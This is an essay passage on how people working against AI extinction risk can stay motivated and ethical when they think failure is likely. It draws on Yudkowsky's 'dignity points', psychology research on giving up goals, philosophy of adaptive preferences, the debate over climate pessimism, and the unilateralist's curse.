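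Few people could expect to earn a whole point anyway, since that means doubling humanity's odds of survival. A hundredth of a point is more realistic, and would raise that chance from 0.1% to about 0.1007%. Nobody could observe a change that small, so in practice a person who wants a goal she can expect to reach will aim at something like finishing a paper.

### What people report about themselves

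Some people find the reachable goal less motivating. AI_WAIFU wrote in a reply to Yudkowsky's 2022 post that trying to help humanity die with dignity was "on an emotional level" the same as giving up, whatever the odds. AI_WAIFU expected to fight less hard for dignity than for a wonderful future and, if humanity survived, did not want to look back on having made dignity the goal.

Ladish told a reader of his post that he had spoken the day before to a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying that everyone's plans would fail. Ladish was fairly sure that this effect was real, but not sure how large it was. He was very confident that the language of dignity was bad for him personally, but much less confident that playing to one's outs would suit other people better.

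The same bad news can affect people in opposite ways. One commenter said that Yudkowsky's post had helped convince them to try to solve alignment, because they now saw that they could not leave it to the experts. Another LessWrong user, who put the chance of doom within twenty years at about 90%, had become too depressed to take another job as stressful as the last one. This user thought it would be more dignified to earn a lot of money and donate it.

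Ruby puts the chance of a good outcome at perhaps 3% to 5% but keeps working, says giving up would feel worse than fighting, and takes satisfaction in the thought of having lived virtuously. This could be a counterexample to the 70% claim, or it could support the claim, since a person can be fairly sure of living virtuously even if she is almost sure the world will end.

These anecdotes all come from people who were still reading and writing about the problem. Anyone who had lost all motivation had probably stopped commenting. The discouraged researcher may also have been reacting more to constant criticism than to low odds. Low motivation can cause pessimism as well as result from it. Ruby suspects that feeling stuck causes the brain to reduce motivation, and notices that depression makes every prediction gloomier.

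### Goals that are near and goals that are likely

Psychologists have good evidence that near goals help. In a classic experiment published in 1981, Albert Bandura and Dale Schunk gave 42 pages of subtraction to children who were far behind in arithmetic and had little interest in it. The children worked on their own over seven sessions. Bandura and Schunk suggested to some of them that they aim for six pages a session, and to others that they aim to finish all 42 pages by the end. A third group had no goal.

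Both goals required the same amount of work. The children who aimed for six pages a session learned more, became more confident and grew more interested in subtraction. The distant goal had no detectable benefit.

The experiment supports the use of working targets. Aiming for six pages a day helped the children, and the purpose of the exercise was still to learn subtraction. But the 42 pages were within reach too, so the two goals differed much more in how near they were than in how likely the children were to reach them. Each page also taught the children some subtraction, whereas a safety researcher can meet every deadline on a project that turns out to be useless.

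The difference between a near goal and a likely one matters when a person chooses a project. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival. One project has a 70% chance of adding a tenth of a bit to the log odds of survival, and another has a 5% chance of adding five bits. The first raises the chance of survival by an average of 0.005 percentage points and the second by 0.15, thirty times as much. A researcher who chooses the first because she expects it to succeed would have to be thirty times as productive on it to make up the difference.

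She can instead choose the project that will probably fail and divide it into weekly steps, such as building a test and running it on a small model. Each week, she then has a goal she can expect to reach.

### Giving up what is out of reach

Early researchers who studied how people manage their goals assumed that persistence was best. According to *Self-Regulation and Wellbeing When Facing a Blocked Parenthood Goal*, later theorists added that people need to let go of some goals in time.

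The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues tested this idea in three studies, reported in *Adaptive self-regulation of unattainable goals* (2003). The first involved 115 undergraduates, the second 120 younger and older adults, and the third 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. The researchers measured how easily people gave up goals they could not reach (goal disengagement) and how readily they took up new ones (goal reengagement). Both tendencies could go along with greater well-being.

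The parents' situation comes closest to that of someone who expects the world to end, but the questionnaire measures how people usually react when they have to abandon a goal. A mother who lets go of goals easily might have given up a promotion or a holiday to look after her child. Her score does not show that she stopped hoping for the child's recovery, or that she would have been happier if she had.

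There are now far more studies of this kind. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined 235 of them. The table gives its main results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no connection. The last row is about flexibility, a general readiness to adjust one's goals to circumstances.

| Tendency | Distress | Well-being | Progress on goals |
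|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up unattainable goals | −0.12 | no clear connection | −0.13 |
| Taking up new goals | −0.21 | 0.26 | 0.10, not clearly above zero |
| Flexibility | −0.27 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

These effects are modest. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.12 means that about 54% of the people who give up goals more easily than average are also less distressed than average. With no connection, it would be 50%. For new goals and well-being, the figure is about 58%.

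Riddell and colleagues found that people who give up on goals tend to have less stress, anxiety and depression, but are not noticeably happier or more satisfied unless they find something new to pursue. They also make less progress on their goals. The researchers rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality because results varied widely, journals may have favoured positive findings, and only about 36% of the studies followed people over time or ran experiments. In those stronger studies, giving up was still linked to lower distress and less progress.

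*Situational and Dispositional Goal Adjustment* (2013) distinguished how people usually respond to unreachable goals from how they responded to one particular goal they could no longer reach. Those who had given up more on that goal at the start of the study became more depressed over time. Giving up may have harmed them, or the people who gave up most may have suffered the worst setbacks.

Most of this research measures how people feel, but the case for dignity points depends on how well they work. Most of the goals studied were also personal ones that people could replace. A student who does not get into medical school can train as a nurse, and may be just as happy. Someone who gives up on humanity's survival can also choose another goal, such as learning the piano, but she will lose that too if the world ends.

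The findings are more useful if one treats goals as a hierarchy. A person might run to lose weight, and lose weight to be healthy. If she injures her knee, she can switch from running to dieting without giving up on her health. Riddell and colleagues cite experiments in which people often made more progress towards a larger aim after dropping a smaller one they could not reach. This is a good reason for a researcher to abandon an alignment method that isn't working, but not to abandon survival, which is her larger aim.

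Several psychologists in this field also hold that people suffer if they stop caring about a goal but keep working towards it, or stop working but keep caring. Yudkowsky told his readers not to invest all their emotion in survival, but to keep raising its odds. On this theory, if they detach themselves from survival, they may suffer from working towards a goal they no longer care about. Dignity points might prevent this by giving them something else to care about while they work, but none of these studies tested that.

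### Gloomy messages and the work people do after them

Goal studies don't show how people respond to being told that a disaster is coming. The largest relevant experiment is about climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of the 11 or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

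One group read a "doom and gloom" text. It warned that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that people who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas were overlooking most of what could happen within a young adult's lifetime.

The researchers then asked everyone about their beliefs, their support for climate policies, and whether they would share a fact about meat and dairy on social media. Finally, they offered people the chance to plant real trees by doing a dull task. Each page had 60 numbers, and people had to pick out the ones with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for every page a person finished, up to eight pages.

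The gloomy text raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other approach. Yet people who read it appeared to plant fewer trees than the control group. It also reduced support for climate policies among people who already had doubts about climate change.

This may be evidence that gloom makes people talk more and work less, but time is a simpler explanation. The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people may have had limited time for a survey. Three others seemed to reduce planting as well: a text and writing task about local climate disasters, an appeal to work together, and a letter to a child who would read it as an adult in 2055. The last two were hardly gloomy. However, some of the negative effects remained when Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time.

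They suggest that vivid descriptions of the damage may also have made one person's trees seem futile. If so, that weakens the case for dignity points. A tree is a small but certain contribution to solving an enormous problem, and people could earn one in a few minutes. Such a reachable goal should keep a pessimist working, but the gloomy text may have made people less willing to pursue it.

Another group read a hopeful text about past successes, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, and about protests that had changed policy. They did not plant more trees than the control group either. None of the 11 approaches increased planting before the adjustment for time.

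The experiment is weak evidence about the effects of accurate pessimism. The gloomy text described how bad climate change could be but gave no probability that people would fail to stop it, and a person can be terrified of a disaster that she expects humanity to prevent. The text was also meant to upset people, so nobody can tell whether they responded to the facts or to the tone. And eight pages of numbers are a poor model of a career, in which someone has years to get used to bad news.

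Keeping score may not motivate people much either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* describes a later comparison of several approaches, in which telling people the size of their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour. Like a carbon footprint, dignity points measure one person's effect on a vast problem, though they count good rather than harm.

No comparable experiment on messages about AI doom seems to exist. A useful one would vary the odds and the goal separately. Researchers could recruit several hundred programmers, give half of them a hard problem, and tell them, truthfully, that 5% of people solved it. The other half would get an easier problem with a 50% success rate. In each half, some programmers would be asked to solve the problem and others to improve on the best partial solution so far. If the 70% claim is right, asking for an improvement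 should help most on the hard problem. The researchers would need to count solutions as well as hours worked, because people asked for an improvement might work longer and still solve the problem less often.

### How Yudkowsky stays sane

Yudkowsky's December 2025 post, *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, describes how he copes with expecting the end of the world. He wrote it because fellow LessWrong writer Raymond Arnold asked him to, and he did not expect it to help.

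His first method comes from writing fiction. He says a character who goes mad because the world is ending is a cliché, and he wouldn't choose to write that character or to be one. He traces his habit of avoiding such roles to about age nine, when he decided not to become the obvious, dramatic version of a clever child.

His second method is to remember that the end of the world is not about him. As a teenager he tried to speed up the creation of self-improving AI, which he now considers a mistake. He reviewed what he had got wrong and changed how he worked, but he made no great show of regret, because that would have turned the focus back to himself. This fits awkwardly with his 2022 offer of a hundred personal points to anyone who earned one for humanity, since a person who works for personal points is making the end of the world partly about herself.

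The third method is simply to decide to stay sane. Yudkowsky compares it to how he occasionally gets himself out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few moments, then lets that picture lead him to do it. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, and he insists that he isn't talking himself into a false belief. In the same way, he refuses to picture himself falling apart as the end approaches.

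He doubts that other people can copy any of this. He says they have different problems and lack mental habits that he has practised until he hardly notices them. He warns readers who do not recognise what he is describing not to force an interpretation on it. He calls sanity a "skill issue", meaning that people can hope to learn it, but he makes an exception for problems with brain chemistry, where medication may work better than clear thinking.

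Arnold replied that he found this sort of advice useful. He had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about the danger, and it helped to hear that he could choose not to be. Another reader thought Yudkowsky had missed the harder problem, which is that someone whose life had meaning because she hoped to leave a mark on the world may be calm and still not know what to do once she thinks the world will end.

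None of the three methods depends on expecting to succeed or on having an easier goal. That fits Yudkowsky's reported belief that he can work on unlikely plans and most people can't. But his trick for getting out of bed suggests that the 70% claim may conflate two kinds of expectation. To get up and run an experiment this afternoon, a researcher may need to feel sure that she will run it, but she can feel sure of that while thinking that humanity has a 3% chance of survival.

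Yudkowsky tells his readers to find their own ways of staying sane. Bensinger gave similar advice about motivation in 2022, suggesting that people try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. A researcher could spend two months working for dignity points and two months working to win, and keep a record of her hours and plans. It would be better for her to ask a colleague which plans might actually help, without saying which period each came from, than to judge the result only by how she felt.

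## Can it be right for the goal itself to change?

The researcher who tries out dignity points for two months still wants humanity to survive, and would drop the points if they made her plans worse. Someone else might find that she no longer cares about survival, or that she cares more about facing the end bravely and truthfully. Her final goal has then changed, and she needs a reason for that other than the low odds of survival.

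### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes, so he declares them sour and stops wanting them. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made the fox the standard example of an adaptive preference, one that has shifted to fit what a person can get. Elster used the example to criticize utilitarians who judge how well off people are by whether they get what they want. On their view, the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him, because he no longer wants them. Elster finds that hard to accept, since the fox stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them.

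The same view implies that extinction would not harm people who had given up on survival. If all eight billion of us decided that survival was impossible and stopped wanting it, our deaths would frustrate nobody's wish to live. But few people would think our despair made extinction any less bad.

Elster objects to only some changes of this kind. He contrasts the fox with people who know their options are limited and deliberately shape their desires to fit, as the Stoics recommended. He calls this character planning. According to *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011), Elster also thinks that adaptive preferences tend to overshoot, and usually lower the value a person places on what she can't have, while character planning is more likely to raise the value she places on what she can have. A mountaineer with a ruined knee is planning her character if she teaches herself to enjoy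 walking in the valleys, but she is closer to the fox if she finds herself saying that climbers are all show-offs.

Colburn thinks Elster never found a clear line between the two. He asks instead whether the cause of a desire has to stay hidden in order to work. It isn't enough to say that the fox's change is unconscious, because people also get hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks the worse of those desires. Colburn gives the example of a cinema that makes its audience want ice cream in the interval by flashing single frames of it during the film, too briefly for anyone to notice. If they learn what happened, they may reject the craving or find their own reasons for wanting ice cream. In either case, the hidden frames no longer explain what they sincerely want. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realizes he believes it only because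 they are too high.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with desires that begin this way. He points out that what first caused a desire may differ from why a person keeps it. He had earlier proposed a more lenient test, under which an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. Breakey quotes and defends this test in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*. Bruckner (2011) adds that the person should examine how she came to have the preference as well as what it is for.

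As an example of a desire with a bad history, Breakey describes a woman whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich. She grew up to love the game. Taking it away from her now would harm her, whatever one thinks of her parents.

### A researcher who has stopped caring

Consider a researcher who wanted humanity to survive when she put the chance at 50%. She now puts it at 0.1%, and she says she no longer minds whether humanity survives, as long as it ends truthfully. There could be several explanations for why she now says this.

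She may have persuaded herself that humanity was never worth saving, which would be the fox's mistake. Breakey stresses that the fox goes wrong by forming a belief about the grapes without any evidence. Bad odds of survival likewise give her no evidence about what humanity is worth.

Or she may have buried the desire without losing it. Breakey describes people who dwell on the faults of something they can't have until they seem to hate it, but admit as soon as it becomes available that they always wanted it. Good news would show whether she is one of them. If a treaty raised the chance of survival to 50% tomorrow and she went straight back to work, that would mean she had never stopped caring.

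The desire may also be gone, and she may know why. Breakey thinks such changes are often reasonable. He calls them Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it unwise to want things one is unlikely to get. To get over a former lover, someone only has to see that he will be happier when he stops longing for her, and he can still think she was attractive. Since nearly everyone wants to be happy, Breakey expects people to endorse most changes like this when they think about them, and so to pass Bruckner's test.

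The researcher passes easily if she judges the change by her new values, because a person who doesn't care about survival won't miss caring about it, but if she judges it by her old values, she has to explain why her peace of mind is worth more than the help she would have given. She wanted survival largely for other people's sake, and survival matters as much to them as it did before. Getting over a lover is a poor guide to her case because it is mainly a matter of one's own happiness.

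Breakey thinks a person's own happiness can justify adapting what she wants for herself, but not deciding what other people should have. A woman who has stopped wanting a career because her society offers her none can reasonably plan her own life accordingly, but she would make the fox's mistake if she concluded that a career would be wrong for her daughters. Similarly, the researcher may retire and write poetry, but if she manages a fund that donors set up to prevent extinction, she shouldn't spend it on a monument.

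Her old self could also have foreseen that ceasing to care about survival might do practical harm. Suppose humanity can survive only if it gets a lucky break, which has a 2% chance of happening and would raise its chance of survival to 50%. Its overall chance is then 1%. If many researchers have stopped caring by the time the break comes, it might raise the chance only to 25%. By changing what they wanted, they would have halved humanity's overall chance to 0.5%. So anyone who still cares about survival has a reason to go on caring, unless caring makes her so miserable that she can't work.

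### Giving up a project without giving up what it was for

People sometimes say they have given up a goal when they have given up only one way of reaching it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2022 post imagined someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. It might, for example, make a finite universe infinite. Over the years the inventor grows more pessimistic but can't bear to stop, because so much seems to be at stake. The commenter thinks the inventor overestimated how much was under their control and would do better to work on something possible, such as flying cars.

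Whether flying cars are a good substitute for the time machine depends on what the inventor wanted it for. If the inventor wanted to build something marvellous, flying cars may do very well. If the inventor wanted everyone to have more time to live, flying cars don't help. Medical research would be a better choice, although it would achieve far less than the time machine was supposed to.

The inventor doesn't have to stop valuing time machines in either case. If nothing anyone does can produce one, all the available acts serve that goal equally well, so the goal doesn't affect the choice between them. The inventor can choose on other grounds and still think a time machine would be wonderful.

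A very unlikely goal still matters to a decision if people can affect its chances. People can still affect a 0.1% chance of survival, and this is the main difference between survival and the time machine. The commenter's advice was meant for plans that make sense only if something impossible is true, and it works well against those plans.

A researcher can also ask why she wanted humanity to survive. Perhaps it was so that people could live good lives. If she became convinced that nobody could do anything more to help humanity survive, she could spend the remaining years treating people in pain or helping estranged families make peace. Her project would be new, but she would still be trying to help people live good lives. Her final goal would change only if she stopped caring about that.

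### Activities that depend on later generations

Bad news can also make an activity less worthwhile for someone whose values stay the same. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler explored this in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. His second case comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but those now alive will be the last. This case is useful because readers may be upset by the first mainly because people they love would die violently.

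Scheffler thinks that most of us would lose interest in much of what we do. There would be little point in starting research on a cancer treatment that would take decades to develop, or in planning how to make cities safer in earthquakes. He suspects that the loss would spread to activities with a less obvious connection to the future, such as writing novels or studying history. He finds this surprising, because everyone now alive will die anyway and most of us carry on confidently in spite of it. He concludes that in some ways we depend more on the future existence of strangers than on our own survival.

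A fixed value function can account for this if the value of the activities always depended partly on the future. Suppose a historian gives a day in the archive two points for the pleasure of the work, and eight more if there will be later generations to build on it. She gives a day with friends five points in any case. A day in the archive is then worth 2 + 8*s* points, where *s* is the chance of later generations, so it is worth 9.2 points when *s* is 90% and 2.8 when it is 10%. When *s* falls below 37.5%, she should spend the day with her friends. She is still using the same points as before, though somebody who watched her leave the archive might think she had stopped valuing scholarship.

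In a reply included in the book, Harry Frankfurt thinks that Scheffler exaggerates how much we would lose, because music, friendship and interesting problems can be worthwhile for their own sake even if nobody comes after us. In another reply, Susan Wolf compares Scheffler's despairing people to Alvy Singer, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Humanity will certainly end at some point, and Wolf asks why an earlier end should make our work pointless if the eventual one doesn't make Alvy's homework pointless. She suggests that people facing the end would still have reason to comfort and look after one another.

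The comparison with Alvy works better for some activities than for others. His homework will have done whatever good it can do billions of years before the universe ends, but a treatment that takes forty years to develop will do no good if everyone dies in ten. Novels are harder to classify because they can please readers this year, but their authors may also have been counting on readers in the next century. Scheffler accepts that comfort, friendship and relief from pain would still matter. How much else would lose its value depends partly on how people would react, and his answer is a conjecture.

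If he is right, people have another reason to try to survive, because the value of much of what they do now depends on it. Some ways of failing well would also lose their appeal, such as spending humanity's last years writing an honest history of what went wrong, since nobody would be left to read it. If Frankfurt is right, the last years could contain more that is worth having, but that gives people no reason to stop wanting humanity to survive.

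### Acting well in defeat

On another account, fighting well for a lost cause was always valuable, but people rarely noticed while they had a good chance of winning. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick uses the term "symbolic utility" for the value an act has because of what it stands for, apart from what it causes or is evidence of. Putting flowers on a grave doesn't help the dead person, but it can stand for love, and that may be reason enough to do it. Nozick knew that symbols can also lead people astray, and drew on Freud's account of neurosis, in which someone might wash their hands repeatedly because the washing stands for getting rid of guilt.

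Thomas Hill considers a more serious case in a 1979 article on symbolic protest. He asks why anyone should denounce a grave injustice when doing so will not help the victims. He answers that a member of a group that is doing wrong can separate herself from it by speaking out, whereas her silence may leave her associated with it. This explains why we can admire a hopeless protest without believing that it did some good.

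In *Solemn Courage*, aysja (2026) describes a similar attitude while trying to finish a book, ill with long covid and afraid that AI will kill everyone. The writer sometimes can't see how arranging words could reduce such a threat. The example of Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings* helps, since he sets out for Mordor with no assurance that he will succeed or even live. The writer says that outcomes matter but aren't the source of the motivation, and that there is a problem the writer is going to try to fix.

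This is compatible with wanting survival as much as ever. Frodo goes to Mordor to save the Shire, and would presumably turn back if he learned that the Shire would be safer if he did. But carrying the Ring to Mordor is both brave and useful, and it is harder to decide what to do when the two conflict.

Suppose a researcher can either take a quiet job that would raise humanity's chance of survival by 2% of its current value, or resign in a public protest that would not affect that chance. She has always given survival 1,000 points and the protest one point, whatever happens afterwards.

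| Chance of survival | Gain from the quiet job | Value of the quiet job | Value of the protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 percentage point | 10 points | 1 point |
| 5% | 0.1 percentage points | 1 point | 1 point |
| 0.1% | 0.002 percentage points | 0.02 points | 1 point |

At a 50% chance of survival, the protest is a tenth as valuable as the job, and she might never have thought about it. At 0.1%, the protest is fifty times as valuable as the job. She should switch when the chance falls below 5%, and she can do so without changing her value function.

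But the example gives the protest a very high value. If 1,000 points represent the lives of eight billion people, one point represents eight million lives. Someone who thought her protest was as good as saving a thousand lives, which is still generous, should keep the quiet job until the chance of survival falls below about 1 in 160,000. Someone whose work makes little difference should switch at a much higher chance of survival. If the job would raise humanity's chance by only a millionth of its current value, a protest worth a thousand lives is the better choice whenever that chance is below 12.5%.

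We can also check whether someone's values have stayed the same. The research group that prefers its magnificent warning to the dull repair gives up 0.01 percentage points of humanity's chance of survival. That is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, and it would be just as large if humanity's chance were 50%. If the group's values are fixed and it accepts that loss in a doomed world, it should also have accepted it in a hopeful one. If its members would once have been appalled by the idea, their values have changed.

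They might answer that a noble gesture means more when the cause is lost. If the warning has value only when humanity dies, it would count half the time at a 50% chance of survival and nearly always at 0.1%, so its expected value would roughly double. That is too small a change to explain why a group would go from finding the sacrifice appalling to making it gladly. Nozick could allow a larger change, because he thought symbolic utility need not follow the expected value formula. But the group would then be letting the odds themselves affect how much it values the warning, and could no longer say that the odds had changed only its strategy.

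### When a standard of success stops applying

The Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains, lived through a change that made many of their goals meaningless. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear tells their story through the life of Plenty Coups, their last great chief. A Crow warrior won honour by counting coups, such as by striking an armed enemy with a special stick before harming him. He might also plant the stick in the ground during a battle and refuse to retreat beyond it.

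By the mid-1880s the buffalo were gone, the Crow were living on a reservation, and the United States government had forbidden tribes to fight one another. Late in life, Plenty Coups told his biographer about the buffalo disappearing and said, "After this nothing happened."

Lear takes the remark seriously. He thinks a Crow man could no longer succeed, or even fail, at counting coups. If a man had hit a Sioux visitor with his stick, it would have been an assault or a joke. Since so much of Crow life had been a preparation for hunting and war, people no longer knew what it would mean to live well.

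As a boy, Plenty Coups had a dream that guided him from then on. In it the buffalo disappeared, strange spotted animals took their place, and a storm blew down every tree in a forest except the one where the chickadee lived. The Crow thought of the chickadee as a bird that listens and learns from others. The elders took the dream to mean that the Crow could survive what was coming if they did the same. Plenty Coups led the Crow to side with the United States, take up farming and send their children to school. Lear calls his attitude radical hope, because he trusted that something good would come although nobody yet had the concepts to describe it.

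Critics can object that this was surrender. The Crow helped an army that was conquering the Plains and still lost most of their land, which shrank from about 38 million acres under an 1851 treaty to just over two million. Sitting Bull of the Lakota fought that army. Lear replies that courage requires an accurate view of one's situation, and that the old kind of courage would have sent men to die for a way of life that had already gone. He criticizes Sitting Bull's later support for the Ghost Dance, a religious movement that promised to bring the buffalo back, because he thinks it was a way to avoid facing that loss.

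The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A conqueror would also have advised the Crow to listen and learn, and it is hard to tell how much Plenty Coups's wisdom helped them keep some of their land and how much their usefulness to the army did. But when he laid his war bonnet and coup-stick on the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier near Washington in 1921, he was giving up the old standard of honour without claiming, as the fox would have, that it had been worthless.

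Ordinary standards can also lose their meaning when the world is probably doomed. The parents of a four-year-old usually think that raising her well includes preparing her for adult life. If they become nearly sure that the world will end within ten years, much of that standard no longer applies, and they may need a new idea of what a good childhood is. The goal of survival keeps its meaning, because everyone can still say what would count as success, however unlikely it is. Lear's case is therefore a better argument for rethinking what a good parent or a good career is than for giving up on survival. His kind of hope also requires people to survive, as the Crow did, so that they can look for a new way of life after losing the old one.

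### The argument over climate pessimism

Environmentalists have been debating the same question about climate change. Thaler (2023), in *Eco-Miserabilism and Radical Hope*, uses "eco-miserabilism" for the view that it is already too late to prevent the collapse of civilisation. His main example is the American writer Roy Scranton, who thinks that our civilisation is "already dead" and that we should stop trying to save it. Scranton has written that we need less politics and more hospice care. He recommends accepting the collapse and building cultural "arks" to preserve what people have known, instead of pursuing protest and treaties.

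Thaler presents Andreas Malm's case against this view. Malm, a Swedish writer who defends sabotage as climate protest, accuses the pessimists of treating a probable disaster as certain. If enough people believe them and stop resisting, their prediction will help cause the disaster. He compares them to people who defended slavery in the late eighteenth century on the grounds that it had always existed. Anyone who resists an injustice has to assume that the situation can change.

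Thaler agrees that the call to abandon resistance is a mistake, but he finds something hopeful in the pessimists. On his reading, they are attacking the belief that new technology or ordinary politics will solve the problem, because this belief protects the way of life that is causing it. By declaring that way of life dead, they make room for something they can't yet describe, much as Plenty Coups did. Thaler admits that this reading goes against what they often say, and it may be a better position than the one they hold.

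He also argues that Scranton and those like him confuse the end of one civilisation with the end of the human species, a distinction that matters for AI. Scranton himself thinks that humanity can survive and adapt, and his arks would be useless if nobody were left to open them. He has given up on saving a particular way of life in order to save something else, and a person who expects everyone to die doesn't have that option.

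Climate change can also be more or less severe. If the world fails to keep warming below 1.5°C, it can still try to keep it below 2°C, and each tenth of a degree avoided will spare some people a great deal of harm. An activist who moves from the first target to the second is still trying to protect people from the heat. When the threat is extinction, there is usually no lesser target like this, unless some people might survive the catastrophe or the world might delay it by a few years. Either outcome would be worth a lot to someone who had always cared about people's lives.

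Even when a goal really is lost, it may be better not to replace it at once. Menges and Altehenger (2025), in *The Value of Climate Despair*, consider someone whose family dies in a flood that also destroys the house they had built together. If she woke the next morning with new desires that fitted her circumstances perfectly, she would have no frustrated wishes, but Menges and Altehenger find something cold and even frightening about her. They think that despair shows how much a person cared, and is an accurate way of taking in how bad things are.

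Menges and Altehenger add that despair may give people time to reconsider what they value. Psychologists have found that sad people tend to take longer over decisions, pay more attention to detail and rely less on stereotypes. Menges and Altehenger suggest that despair has similar effects once the worst of the pain has passed, though they say this is partly armchair reasoning. They also deny that despair always makes people passive. The sociologist Deborah Gould found that despair was widespread before and during the militant AIDS activism of the 1980s in the United States. In three studies of people who supported racial equality or climate action, those who felt more political despair were also more likely to vote, sign petitions and attend peaceful demonstrations. The despair may not have caused this, since people who care a lot about a cause are likely both to despair over it and to work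 for it.

Someone who has just lowered her estimate of humanity's chances to 0.1% might therefore wait some months before deciding that she no longer cares about survival. Meanwhile, she can change her plans as much as the new estimate warrants.

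## Does probable failure loosen moral limits?

A desperate person might consider plans that involve lying, stealing or hurting people. If she cares only about humanity's survival, she has no obvious reason to rule them out. An act that raised the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives in expectation, counting only people now alive, so on a simple calculation it would be justified even if it killed a few innocent people.

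This problem comes from the size of the stakes, not the low odds, because improving the odds by one in 100,000 is worth as much in a hopeful world as in a doomed one. But someone who thinks everyone will soon be dead may also feel she has nothing left to lose.

### Ethics at the price of failure

In Yudkowsky's 2022 post, an imagined questioner suggests lying to the public about how much hope remains, to keep people calm and raise money. Yudkowsky grants that there might be an argument about breaking one's ethics if the world would actually be saved. But he thinks no such act would save it in real life, where acts have side effects that thought experiments leave out. In his view, the liar would give up her principles and everyone would die anyway. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes, and concludes that he is relatively safe to be around when everything looks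 likely to fail.

The main side effect of lying is a loss of trust. If an unexpected hope appears, people will have to act on it together at short notice, and they won't believe anyone who has been deceiving them.

Yudkowsky also discusses robbing a bank to give money to the poor. When asked about the consequences, some people immediately think of insurance costs, the chance of getting caught, and what would happen to a society where people robbed banks for good causes. Others count only the poor people helped, and treat everything else as an objection to thinking about consequences. He advises anyone who reasons this narrowly to stop calculating and ask informally whether the behaviour is good or bad.

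He thinks the idea of dignity is useful here because asking whether a lie is a dignified way to die gives the same answer as a careful calculation, but faster. Ladish, who disliked the slogan, agreed that it was better than his own for warning people against unethical plans. He was frustrated that readers expected such a warning at all, and compared it to writing about standing up to bullies and having to add that one shouldn't murder them.

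Yudkowsky's argument has a gap, however. He awards a point of dignity for doubling a chance that rounds to 0%, even though he thinks humanity will almost certainly die anyway. If a tiny gain is reason enough for honest work, then probable failure alone can't show that a dishonest act would achieve nothing. He needs to add either that forbidden acts don't improve the odds at all or that a tiny improvement doesn't justify violating one's ethics, and his post contains some of both arguments.

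### Does the act help or hurt?

One commenter rejected the whole approach, arguing that results matter and effort doesn't, so people should adopt a forbidden strategy if it adds even something like one in 100,000 to the chance of success. Somebody replied that most people systematically misjudge gains this small, thinking that an act would help when it would do harm.

The reply is strong because side effects can easily be larger than such a small gain. Suppose an act would directly add one in 100,000 to the chance of survival, but has one chance in a thousand of wrecking negotiations for a treaty that would have added two percentage points. The expected loss is then two in 100,000, twice the direct gain. To justify the act, a person would have to know that the chance of wrecking the treaty was below one in 2,000, and nobody can predict politics that precisely.

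Side effects might also help, so uncertainty alone doesn't show that the act is harmful. But there are reasons to expect the effects to be worse than they look. The person thought of the act because of its benefit, so she has probably examined the benefit more closely than the harms, many of which fall on other people's plans. If she doesn't know all the ways humanity could still survive, she can't tell which of them she is ruining. Giving up a principle also feels like a sacrifice, which makes it easy to assume that she gets something in return. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a 2026 essay by Yudkowsky, rejects this assumption, saying that a person can offer to sell her soul, but "the Devil is not buying".

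Worrying about a crime's unforeseen effects doesn't mean stopping all work, though the commenter could object that honest projects have such effects too. Honest projects don't usually begin by hurting someone, and the people planning them can ask others to look for mistakes. Someone planning a serious crime has to hide it from nearly everyone who might talk her out of it.

### When anyone can act alone

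A group can commit too many harmful acts even if its members have good judgement and no bias. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Suppose the step would do harm, and each of 100 people has a 1% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If they judge independently, the chance that all of them get it right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one of them takes the step is about 63%. For *N* people who each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

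Everyone in this example wants what is best for the group. The harm happens because whoever made the largest error makes the decision. In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, released some, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should talk to one another and, if they still disagree, defer to the law or a majority vote. Suppose five people each have a 16% chance of wrongly approving a harmful act. If any of them may act alone, there is a 58% chance that somebody will. If they vote and respect the result, the chance that they approve it is about 3%. A person who can't consult the others can guess how they would vote, or ask how good the act is likely to be given that everyone else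 has decided against it.

The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. Pessimists who have read the same essays may make the same mistakes. If all 100 people were always right or wrong together, the chance that somebody acted would be only 1%, but a vote would not catch the error.

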